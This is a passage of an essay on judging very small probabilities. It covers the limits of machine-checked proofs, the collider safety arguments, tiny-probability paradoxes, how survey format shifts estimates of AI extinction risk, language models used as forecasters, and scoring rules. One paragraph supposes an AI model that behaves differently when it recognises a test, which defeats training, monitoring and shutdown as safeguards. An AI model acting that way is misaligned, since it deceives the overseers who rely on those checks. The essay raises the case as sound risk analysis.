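The best such reason in mathematics is a machine-checked proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. About 45% of the OpenAI papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. A working kernel would reject the kind of sign error that led to their withdrawal.

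Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, but not that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the problem with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A proof of this version would fail to compile, but other mismatches allow a valid proof of a different statement. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

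Checking the statement of a formally proved theorem can be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions.

The kernel may also have bugs, and AI systems have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes the remedy of rechecking each proof with several separately written kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. That proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Lean's developers also provide a version of con-leche in another programming language. When an AI-written proof of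 the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche, as the kernel's creator recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). This much checking makes the chance of a logical slip very small, but every kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

A machine-checked proof would bring P(C) close to 1 for a risk estimate, but it would not change the other two factors. For example, a flawless proof that the Castle Bravo equations implied a yield of 4 to 8 megatons would not have corrected their omission of lithium-7.

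### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues use particle accelerators as their main test case because physicists had calculated how likely one was to destroy the Earth. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together, might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more of itself.

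Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. In 1999 Dar, De Rujula and Heinz estimated how many strangelets those collisions would have made and how many stars the strangelets would have blown up. They concluded from the number of supernovae astronomers see that the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running RHIC.

Their argument had about 30 steps. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to estimate. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in it. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. Their corrected bound was lower, at less than 10⁻¹² per year, so the mistake was harmless, but RHIC had been running for five years before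 anyone noticed it.

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might produce black holes. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments in their 2008 safety analysis. First, several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck in ordinary matter without destroying it. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The paper concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability.

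*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability of a collider disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the chance of an error in such a number is far larger than the number itself. The objection is right about the number, but it doesn't settle whether the collider was too dangerous to run.

Ord and colleagues asked what would make the risk from the LHC acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and said the safety report should not be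 the final word.

The LHC has since run for years without harming anyone. We would expect this whether the risk was 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁴⁰, so it hardly helps us decide between them.

### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

A second argument can lower the floor, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose two arguments for safety each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is then one in 1,000, the floor drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

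Now suppose that half of each argument's chance of failure comes from an assumption they share. This assumption has a one in 2,000 chance of being false, and if it is false, both arguments fail. The floor is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, still half of what it was with one argument, and ten more arguments that use the same assumption would not lower it further.

Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the chance of disaster if the arguments fail is still one in 1,000. If several good arguments for safety all turned out to be wrong, the world would be stranger than experts had thought, and disaster might also be more likely.

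The OpenAI withdrawals show how one error can undermine several results. The sign error was in one manuscript, and the other two were withdrawn because they used its construction. The first two LHC arguments could also fail together, since both depend on the current understanding of how black holes behave at very small scales. The third relies more on observations of old stars, so it adds more protection than another theoretical argument for evaporation would.

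An AI company might argue that its model is safe because training removes bad behaviour, monitoring catches whatever is left, and staff can shut the model down. If the evidence for all three comes from tests, and the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, multiplying the three small chances of failure together gives a number that is far too low.

### The risk if the argument fails

The official's final estimate depends as much on the chance of disaster given a flaw as on the chance of a flaw, but she has less evidence about the former. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest part to estimate. If she had set the chance of disaster given a flaw at 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻³, the second term would have been 10⁻¹², and her final estimate would have been about the same as the report's.

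Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the thing it describes dangerous. A flaw in the proof that black holes evaporate would not create black holes at the LHC, make them neutral, or make them grow quickly. So the chance of disaster given a flaw could well have been below 0.15%. The argument for this may also have flaws, but the series of arguments need not go on forever, because each further layer can multiply the remaining risk by a small number.

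A sensible way to choose the number is to ask what one would believe without the argument. Suppose an astronomer calculates that a particular large asteroid has a 10⁻¹² chance of hitting the Earth next year. Even if she has made a mistake, she knows that such impacts happen about once in 100 million years, so the chance for this asteroid is at most about 10⁻⁸. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake, the total is roughly 10⁻¹¹, which is ten times her calculation but still negligible. Lottery companies can rely on tiny probabilities for a similar reason, since they would soon notice an arithmetic mistake from the payouts.

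There is no such record for an unprecedented AI outcome. Someone whose argument for safety fails has to fall back on a general view of how dangerous AI is, and these views differ by several orders of magnitude. The formula shows that an estimate of one in a billion requires either an extraordinarily reliable argument or a strong reason to expect safety even if the argument is wrong. It can't settle which general view is right.

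### Pascal's mugging

If every argument might be flawed, so might the argument that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

The reply is less convincing when somebody makes a specific promise. In Pascal's mugging, a case Nick Bostrom developed from earlier informal discussions, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a vast reward in return. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the stranger promises to use magic to give the victim 10¹⁸ happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If she gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, paying is worth an expected 1,000 happy days. If she lowers the probability to 10⁻²⁰, the stranger can offer a million times as much. She can't easily say that refusing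 is just as likely to earn the reward, because the promise is some evidence, however weak, that paying will.

If she reasons that her disbelief in magic has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being mistaken, and gives every promise that probability, she will always accept a large enough promise. But the formula doesn't require her to give every promise the same probability. The chance that the stranger can deliver, given that she is wrong about magic, may shrink as the promise grows. For her to resist every possible offer, that chance must shrink at least as fast as the promised value rises, and the possibility of error alone doesn't guarantee this.

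People sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the use of this name for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply to someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% as a mugging, since a 10% chance of death would matter to anybody. It doesn't help someone who thinks the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and is told to act anyway because the future could contain so many people.

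### Ignoring small probabilities

One way to refuse the mugger is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in 2019 and called it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, a decision-maker rounds small probabilities down to zero before working out which option has the highest expected utility, or probability-weighted value. She rounds them only to make the decision and her credence stays above zero, so she doesn't break Cromwell's rule.

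The first difficulty with ignoring probabilities below a threshold is deciding what counts as one possibility. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random from −1 up to some huge number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each outcome has a probability below the threshold, so a player who ignored such outcomes would have none left to consider. Similarly, a forecaster could dismiss a 1% risk of AI catastrophe by dividing it into 10,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million.

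Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a repair called tail discounting, which ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game but gives strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, slightly less than that chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives counts as no better than slightly more than that chance of creating one.

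A further problem is that ignoring small probabilities can lead a person into a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. Suppose her threshold is one in a million, and she holds a ticket that becomes valid if a fair coin lands heads. A valid ticket has a one-in-700,000 chance of paying £10 billion. Before the toss, her chance of winning is one in 1.4 million, so she ignores it and pays £1 for a deal that swaps the ticket for £100 if the coin lands heads. If it does, the ticket's chance of winning rises above her threshold, and she gives up the £100 and another £1 to get it back. She ends up £2 poorer than if she had never traded, or £1 poorer if the coin lands tails. She could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but then she would sometimes have to act against her preferences at the time. Kosonen examines several responses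 of this kind and still considers such money pumps a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

Giving up the threshold also leads to difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. To avoid this, she must refuse a trade that looks excellent or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with every option, including the idea that an outcome's value has a limit.

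Any safe threshold for ignoring small probabilities must be low enough that it does not rule out ordinary precautions. Kokotajlo (2018) observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that rejects the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

People should correct a probability for argument error before comparing it with any threshold. Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ is below any threshold anyone would propose. But if the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if it is, the probability of disaster is one in ten million. A government might reasonably refuse to ignore that when the whole planet is at stake.

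## How people and models report probabilities near zero and one

Even after a forecaster has allowed for mistakes in her argument, the way someone asks for a small probability can change the answer by a factor of several hundred thousand. An effect of that size appeared in a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range forecasting questions) estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI, and tried to persuade one another.

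### Percentages and odds in the XPT survey

The institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. The graduates were largely from the UK and the US, according to a summary that Williams co-wrote. They first answered in percent, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then gave the same sample a list of about ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

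| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percent | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percent | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percent | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction by AI. But the median for AI remained a similar fraction of the median for all causes, two fifths in the first survey and half in the second. People seem to have had a view about AI's share of the danger but no stable view about how large the danger is.

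In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

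The second survey both changed the answer format and added the examples, so we can't tell from it which change mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post presenting the results. One thought the format alone would be enough to change people's answers, because people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages used for elections and other events in the 5% to 95% range. Another suspected the examples, because a list of rare events could lead people to give low probabilities. A third proposed testing the two separately by showing one group rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group common events as odds (1 in 6 for a die landing on five).

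In a later test, Karger's team removed the rarest examples and asked again, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They apparently meant "less likely than anything you have shown me" and expressed this with a number the researchers had supplied. Answers in percent may arise the same way, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and looks for a low percentage will soon reach 1% or 2%.

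It is less clear whether experts would show the same effect. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the second format lowered the experts' answers by four orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, their 3% estimate for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 330,000. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

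The employee's prediction is plausible for an expert who based her estimate on an argument about how AI might escape human control, since a different answer box wouldn't change the argument. But it might change the answer of an expert who has only a general sense that the risk is low but real as easily as it changes the public's. The lower number wouldn't automatically be better in either case. The graduates had no special knowledge of AI in either survey, so neither their 2% nor their 1 in 30 million is a measurement of the risk.

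Even people used to working with probabilities sometimes report zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the tournament's forecasts on each of four extinction questions were exactly 0. Superforecasters made 25 of these 31 forecasts. Some of the zeros were probably tiny probabilities rounded down, but taken literally, each one breaks Cromwell's rule.

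### How often people are wrong when they are certain

In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers general-knowledge questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. When volunteers gave a probability of 1, they were wrong about 20% of the time. Other volunteers judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave their confidence as odds. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were wrong roughly 10% to 15% of the time. A well-calibrated person giving odds of 10,000 to 1 would be wrong about once in 10,000 answers, so these volunteers were wrong at least a thousand times too often.

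Most of the volunteers were willing to bet money on the odds they gave, which suggests they meant them. Confusion about odds doesn't fully explain their overconfidence, because even after a lecture on how odds work, people still said 1,000 to 1 when about 5 to 1 would have been right.

The 1977 volunteers answered trivia questions, some of them deceptive, and made no forecasts. People who regularly find out whether they were right do much better. Gideon Keren found little or no overconfidence in expert bridge players, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found the same for US weather forecasters. But people who forecast human extinction get no such feedback, so their errors may be closer to those of the 1977 volunteers than to those of the weather forecasters.

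### "Fifty-fifty", neglect and unpacking

Numbers in the middle of the scale can be just as misleading. In surveys about unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer, unusually many people answer 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. The surplus disappeared when the researchers replaced an open question with a scale of explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked for ways to redistribute the surplus answers after a survey.

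A few answers of 50% can greatly raise the average estimate of a small risk. If 90 out of 100 people put a risk at 0.1% and the other ten write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 5.1%, about fifty times what the 90 believe. The median stays at 0.1%, which is one reason forecasting researchers usually report medians.

Readers also fall back on fifty-fifty when someone else's estimate is given in words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared verbal, numerical and combined formats in an experiment with 1,202 people. With numbers, readers gave fewer fifty-fifty answers and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Adding words to the numbers did not help further.

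Another difficulty is that asking people about a rare event changes how they treat it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, calls this a "Heisenberg effect". In ordinary life people tend to ignore very unlikely events, as if the probability were zero, but they give such an event far too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described both tendencies in 1979, in their theory of how people choose between gambles. Knowing the mathematics may not help much. In a betting experiment published in 1948, Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta found that people, including professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology, treated low probabilities as higher than they were and high ones as lower.

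A survey about extinction draws attention to extinction, so we would expect its answers to be too high, though we can't tell from this by how much. Experts who think about the subject every day presumably have it in mind already, so the survey may affect their answers less.

Describing an event in more detail also tends to make it seem more probable. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%, although the three together are the same event. Psychologists call this unpacking. Similarly, a questionnaire with separate items on engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and runaway AI systems will probably yield a larger total than a single question about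 AI catastrophe.

Splitting a question can also lower the estimate. The XPT counted humanity as extinct once its population fell below 5,000, which would require the death of about 99.99994% of people. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post by Morris, suspects that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. Grilo would ask about each stage of the decline separately, and expects this to produce a much lower probability of extinction. A disaster seems more likely when a question names more routes to it and less likely when it names more obstacles, so a researcher's choice of how to divide the question partly determines the estimate.

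### Better ways to ask for a small probability

Karger demonstrated one remedy, the comparison event, during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that a person in the United States has a less than one in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Karger mentioned that lightning kills about one person in 300,000. Rodriguez thought stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised the estimate to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around one in 50,000, so the error had shrunk from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4.

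Here a comparison event raised the estimate, whereas the list in the XPT survey drastically lowered it. This is only one successful example, and Karger doesn't know whether the method helps on average. It can also mislead people. In a 1978 study, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from 40 different causes. They told some participants beforehand that motor accidents killed 50,000, and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The second group tended to give lower estimates for the other causes.

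Giving respondents several comparison events, spread evenly from common to extremely rare, should pull them less towards any one number. They place the event in question between two of the comparison events and then narrow the range. The comparisons give them something relevant to reason with when the event is death by lightning or bee sting, but for extinction by AI they only show how small one in a million is, because none of them resembles it. Karger suggests working up to such questions gradually, for instance by asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person fifty years from now. Past lightning deaths are on record, but the record is less relevant to that question than to one about next year.

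Stan Pinsent, another commenter on Morris's post, suggests having respondents choose a tenfold band, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, before picking a number within it. They wouldn't need to know the odds of a lightning strike to do this. Pinsent would also show people what their answers imply. If someone put the risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the interviewer would point out that she is attributing 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and let her change either number.

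A logarithmic scale does something similar on paper. It gives the step from 0.001% to 0.01% as much room as the step from 1% to 10%, whereas an ordinary scale from 0% to 100% squeezes everything below 1% into its first hundredth. In 2000 Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues combined the two for medical surveys, using an ordinary scale with a magnifying glass over the part below 1%, which they marked logarithmically. But a logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the designer has to choose its lowest value. Anyone who marks the bottom to mean "as unlikely as possible" will then report that value, just as some respondents in Karger's second test chose the lowest number available.

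Asking for the probability that an event will not happen can also show that an estimate is less precise than it looks. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and, half an hour later, gives its absence a 95% chance. These answers put the risk at either 1% or 5%, a fivefold difference. The same four-point gap would hardly matter if both answers were 48%, because the risk would then be either 48% or 52%. Asking both questions doesn't show which answer is right.

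Careful instructions help clarify what the endpoints mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told survey respondents that 0% means certainty that something will never occur, 100% means certainty that it will, and 50% means it is equally likely either way. These definitions should discourage people from answering 0% carelessly or 50% when they have no idea. However, the instructions give no guidance on probabilities between 0% and 1%, where two respondents who both mean "very unlikely" can differ by a factor of a thousand.

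Morris reports that some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a catastrophe given the smaller probability as if it had been given the larger one. Pinsent replies that small estimates are more often too high than too low, because people rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001% and will say 0.001% when they mean something much smaller. This bias seems likely for people answering in percent, but less so for people who have just read a list of one-in-a-million events.

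Researchers can settle some of this with events whose true probability they know. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about low and medium probabilities. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the result would hold. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming. The case for most of these remedies therefore rests on common sense and small demonstrations.

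### Expert panels and the definition of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

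Those numbers depend heavily on how fast the experts expect AI to advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For a catastrophe by 2050, the estimates are 1% and 5%. The institute describes the overall difference as roughly fivefold, but for the 2030 estimates it is more than twelvefold.

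A much larger number came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design.

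| Panel | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts | The same | 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP experts | AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

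The LEAP experts' estimates depend heavily on how the disaster is defined. Lowering the threshold from a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion raised their estimate for 2050 from 2% to 62%. The same panel gave a 25% chance that the smaller disaster, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough probability of 16% by 2031, which is within the range of the Delphi experts' answers for single risks. The two groups may therefore disagree much less than one would expect from comparing 0.3% with 21.5%.

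Saeri and colleagues make the same point about forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe means about 800 million deaths rather than one million. They also warn that small changes in their definitions could push individual risks above or below 10%. During pilot testing they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year.

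The form of the question probably contributed too. Each expert in the Delphi study distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed options tend towards equal shares, which here would be 20 points each. The averages differ from risk to risk, so the answers weren't all equal, but this format makes 0.1% an unnatural answer. The published figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while LEAP reports medians. And experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, which may favour people who study a risk because it worries them.

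The deadline can affect an estimate even more than the threshold does. In another of the institute's projects, which Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks studying one another's arguments. The sceptics put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. But when the question covered the next 1,000 years, and included AI disasters that at least halve the population and badly damage human wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently expected trouble after 2100, which readers could not have inferred from their 0.1% estimate.

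### Language models as forecasters

Since September 2026 the institute has also collected forecasts from AI systems. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) asks four leading language models about catastrophic risks and takes the median of their answers. At launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months, mentioned earlier, comes from AIRO. Its medians for the same event were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The lowest was close to the LEAP experts' 2%.

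The first two medians imply a steep rise in risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, the remaining years average about 0.14% each, 14 times the first year's risk. This rise may reflect the models' actual estimates, or 0.01% may be a stock answer for "almost certainly not this year", in which case its exact size means little. Asking about several deadlines in between, sometimes in odds, would help distinguish these explanations.

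Good forecasts on other questions are some reason to take the models' answers seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had beaten the bots in every comparison up to then. Both results are little evidence of accuracy at probabilities like one in 10,000, because checking those would take an enormous number of questions.

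In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models as the whole panel. Each copy of a model plays a different kind of expert, gives an estimate with reasons, reads an anonymous summary of the others' views and revises. To check accuracy, they had the models predict AI agents' success rates on hacking tasks from other agents' results. Panels run on the two strongest models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a simple average of the other agents' results.

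An error of five percentage points is small when an agent succeeds 40% of the time, but a panel with that error can't distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 1% one. The calibration check has a similar limit, because the lowest of its ten equal bands covers every prediction from 0% to 10%. The models' stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, two on cybercrime and one on rising sea levels. The models agreed with the human panels on most quantities and diverged most over distant dates and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. In the ransomware study, one persistent gap came from an ambiguous question. The models' written reasons showed that they had interpreted the condition attached to the estimate differently, and the gap closed when Lorenz and Fritz reworded it.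 Human panels have the same problem, but researchers can't quickly reconvene forty specialists to ask what they assumed.

Models also make it easy to repeat the XPT experiment properly. A researcher can ask the same model for a percentage in one conversation and for odds in another, with or without a list of examples, and the first answer can't influence the second. Two studies from 2026 apply related tests. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models assign a number from 0 to 100 to eleven expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain", and compares the results with those from people. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks models for the probability of an event, of its complement, and of the same event with a higher or lower threshold, sometimes within one conversation and sometimes in separate ones. Separate conversations are a harder test for extreme probabilities, because the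 model can't produce a matching 99% by subtracting its earlier 1% from 100%.

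## Scoring extreme forecasts and how those about AI have turned out

Researchers grade a probability forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. The two most common rules treat forecasts near 50% similarly but differ greatly near 0% and 100%.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast gets 0.11 if the event doesn't happen and 2.3 if it does.

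Statisticians call both rules proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating her real credence. The rules differ in how much she loses by stating something else. If the true probability is q and she says p, her expected Brier score is worse by (p − q)², and her expected log score is worse by

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The table applies this to an event whose true probability is 1%.

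| Stated probability | Extra expected Brier penalty | Extra expected log penalty | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.96 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 | almost 1 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite | 1 | infinite |

If a forecaster believes an event has a 1% chance but reports zero, her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0001. It would get worse by the same amount if she reported 2%, or if she reported 51% for a fair coin toss. A tournament that uses the Brier score therefore gives her almost no reason to work out whether a risk is one in 200 or one in a million.

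With the log score, the penalty for giving a low probability to something that happens grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. A forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty, so good forecasts on other questions can't repair the forecaster's average. Organisers who use the log score often limit forecasts to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9%, which protects careless forecasters but prevents anyone from reporting a smaller probability.

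Even with the log score, an overconfident forecaster can stay ahead for a long time. Suppose Dora says 1% and Emil says 0.1% on each of 100 independent questions, and the true probability is always 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 events happens. In that case Emil beats Dora on both scores, although he understated every risk tenfold. If one event happens, Dora wins, and Emil would need about 180 questions without an event to make up for it on the Brier score, or about 250 on the log score.

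It is still worth asking forecasters for precise numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency and rounded them to coarser categories, such as the seven verbal grades that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate under every scoring rule the researchers used, even though it could have helped by making overconfident answers less extreme. The finest scale they list is whole percentages, so while their result supports distinguishing 3% from 10%, it leaves open whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%.

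### How many quiet trials a tiny probability needs

If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without the event, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

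| Claim | Trials needed without the event |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | About 300 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

After 3,000 trials without the event, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.1%, because a run like that would occur at most 5% of the time if the probability were 0.1% or more. If the event happens once, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 trials.

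The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster's record. To show that events she rates at 0.1% are that rare, she would need 3,000 such forecasts on unrelated questions, with none of the events happening. At one forecast a day, that would take more than eight years. The XPT had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Even if all 38 had been about very unlikely events and none had happened, the record would only have supported the claim that such events happen less than about 8% of the time.

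Nobody can establish a probability of one in a million for an AI catastrophe by checking forecasts against outcomes. People have good grounds for some probabilities that small, but those grounds come from an argument about how the event happens. A player of the British national lottery, who picks six numbers out of 59, knows that her chance of the jackpot is one in 45 million because she can count the combinations, without having to watch 135 million draws. But a probability derived this way is only as reliable as the argument behind it, which may be mistaken.

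### Years without a catastrophe

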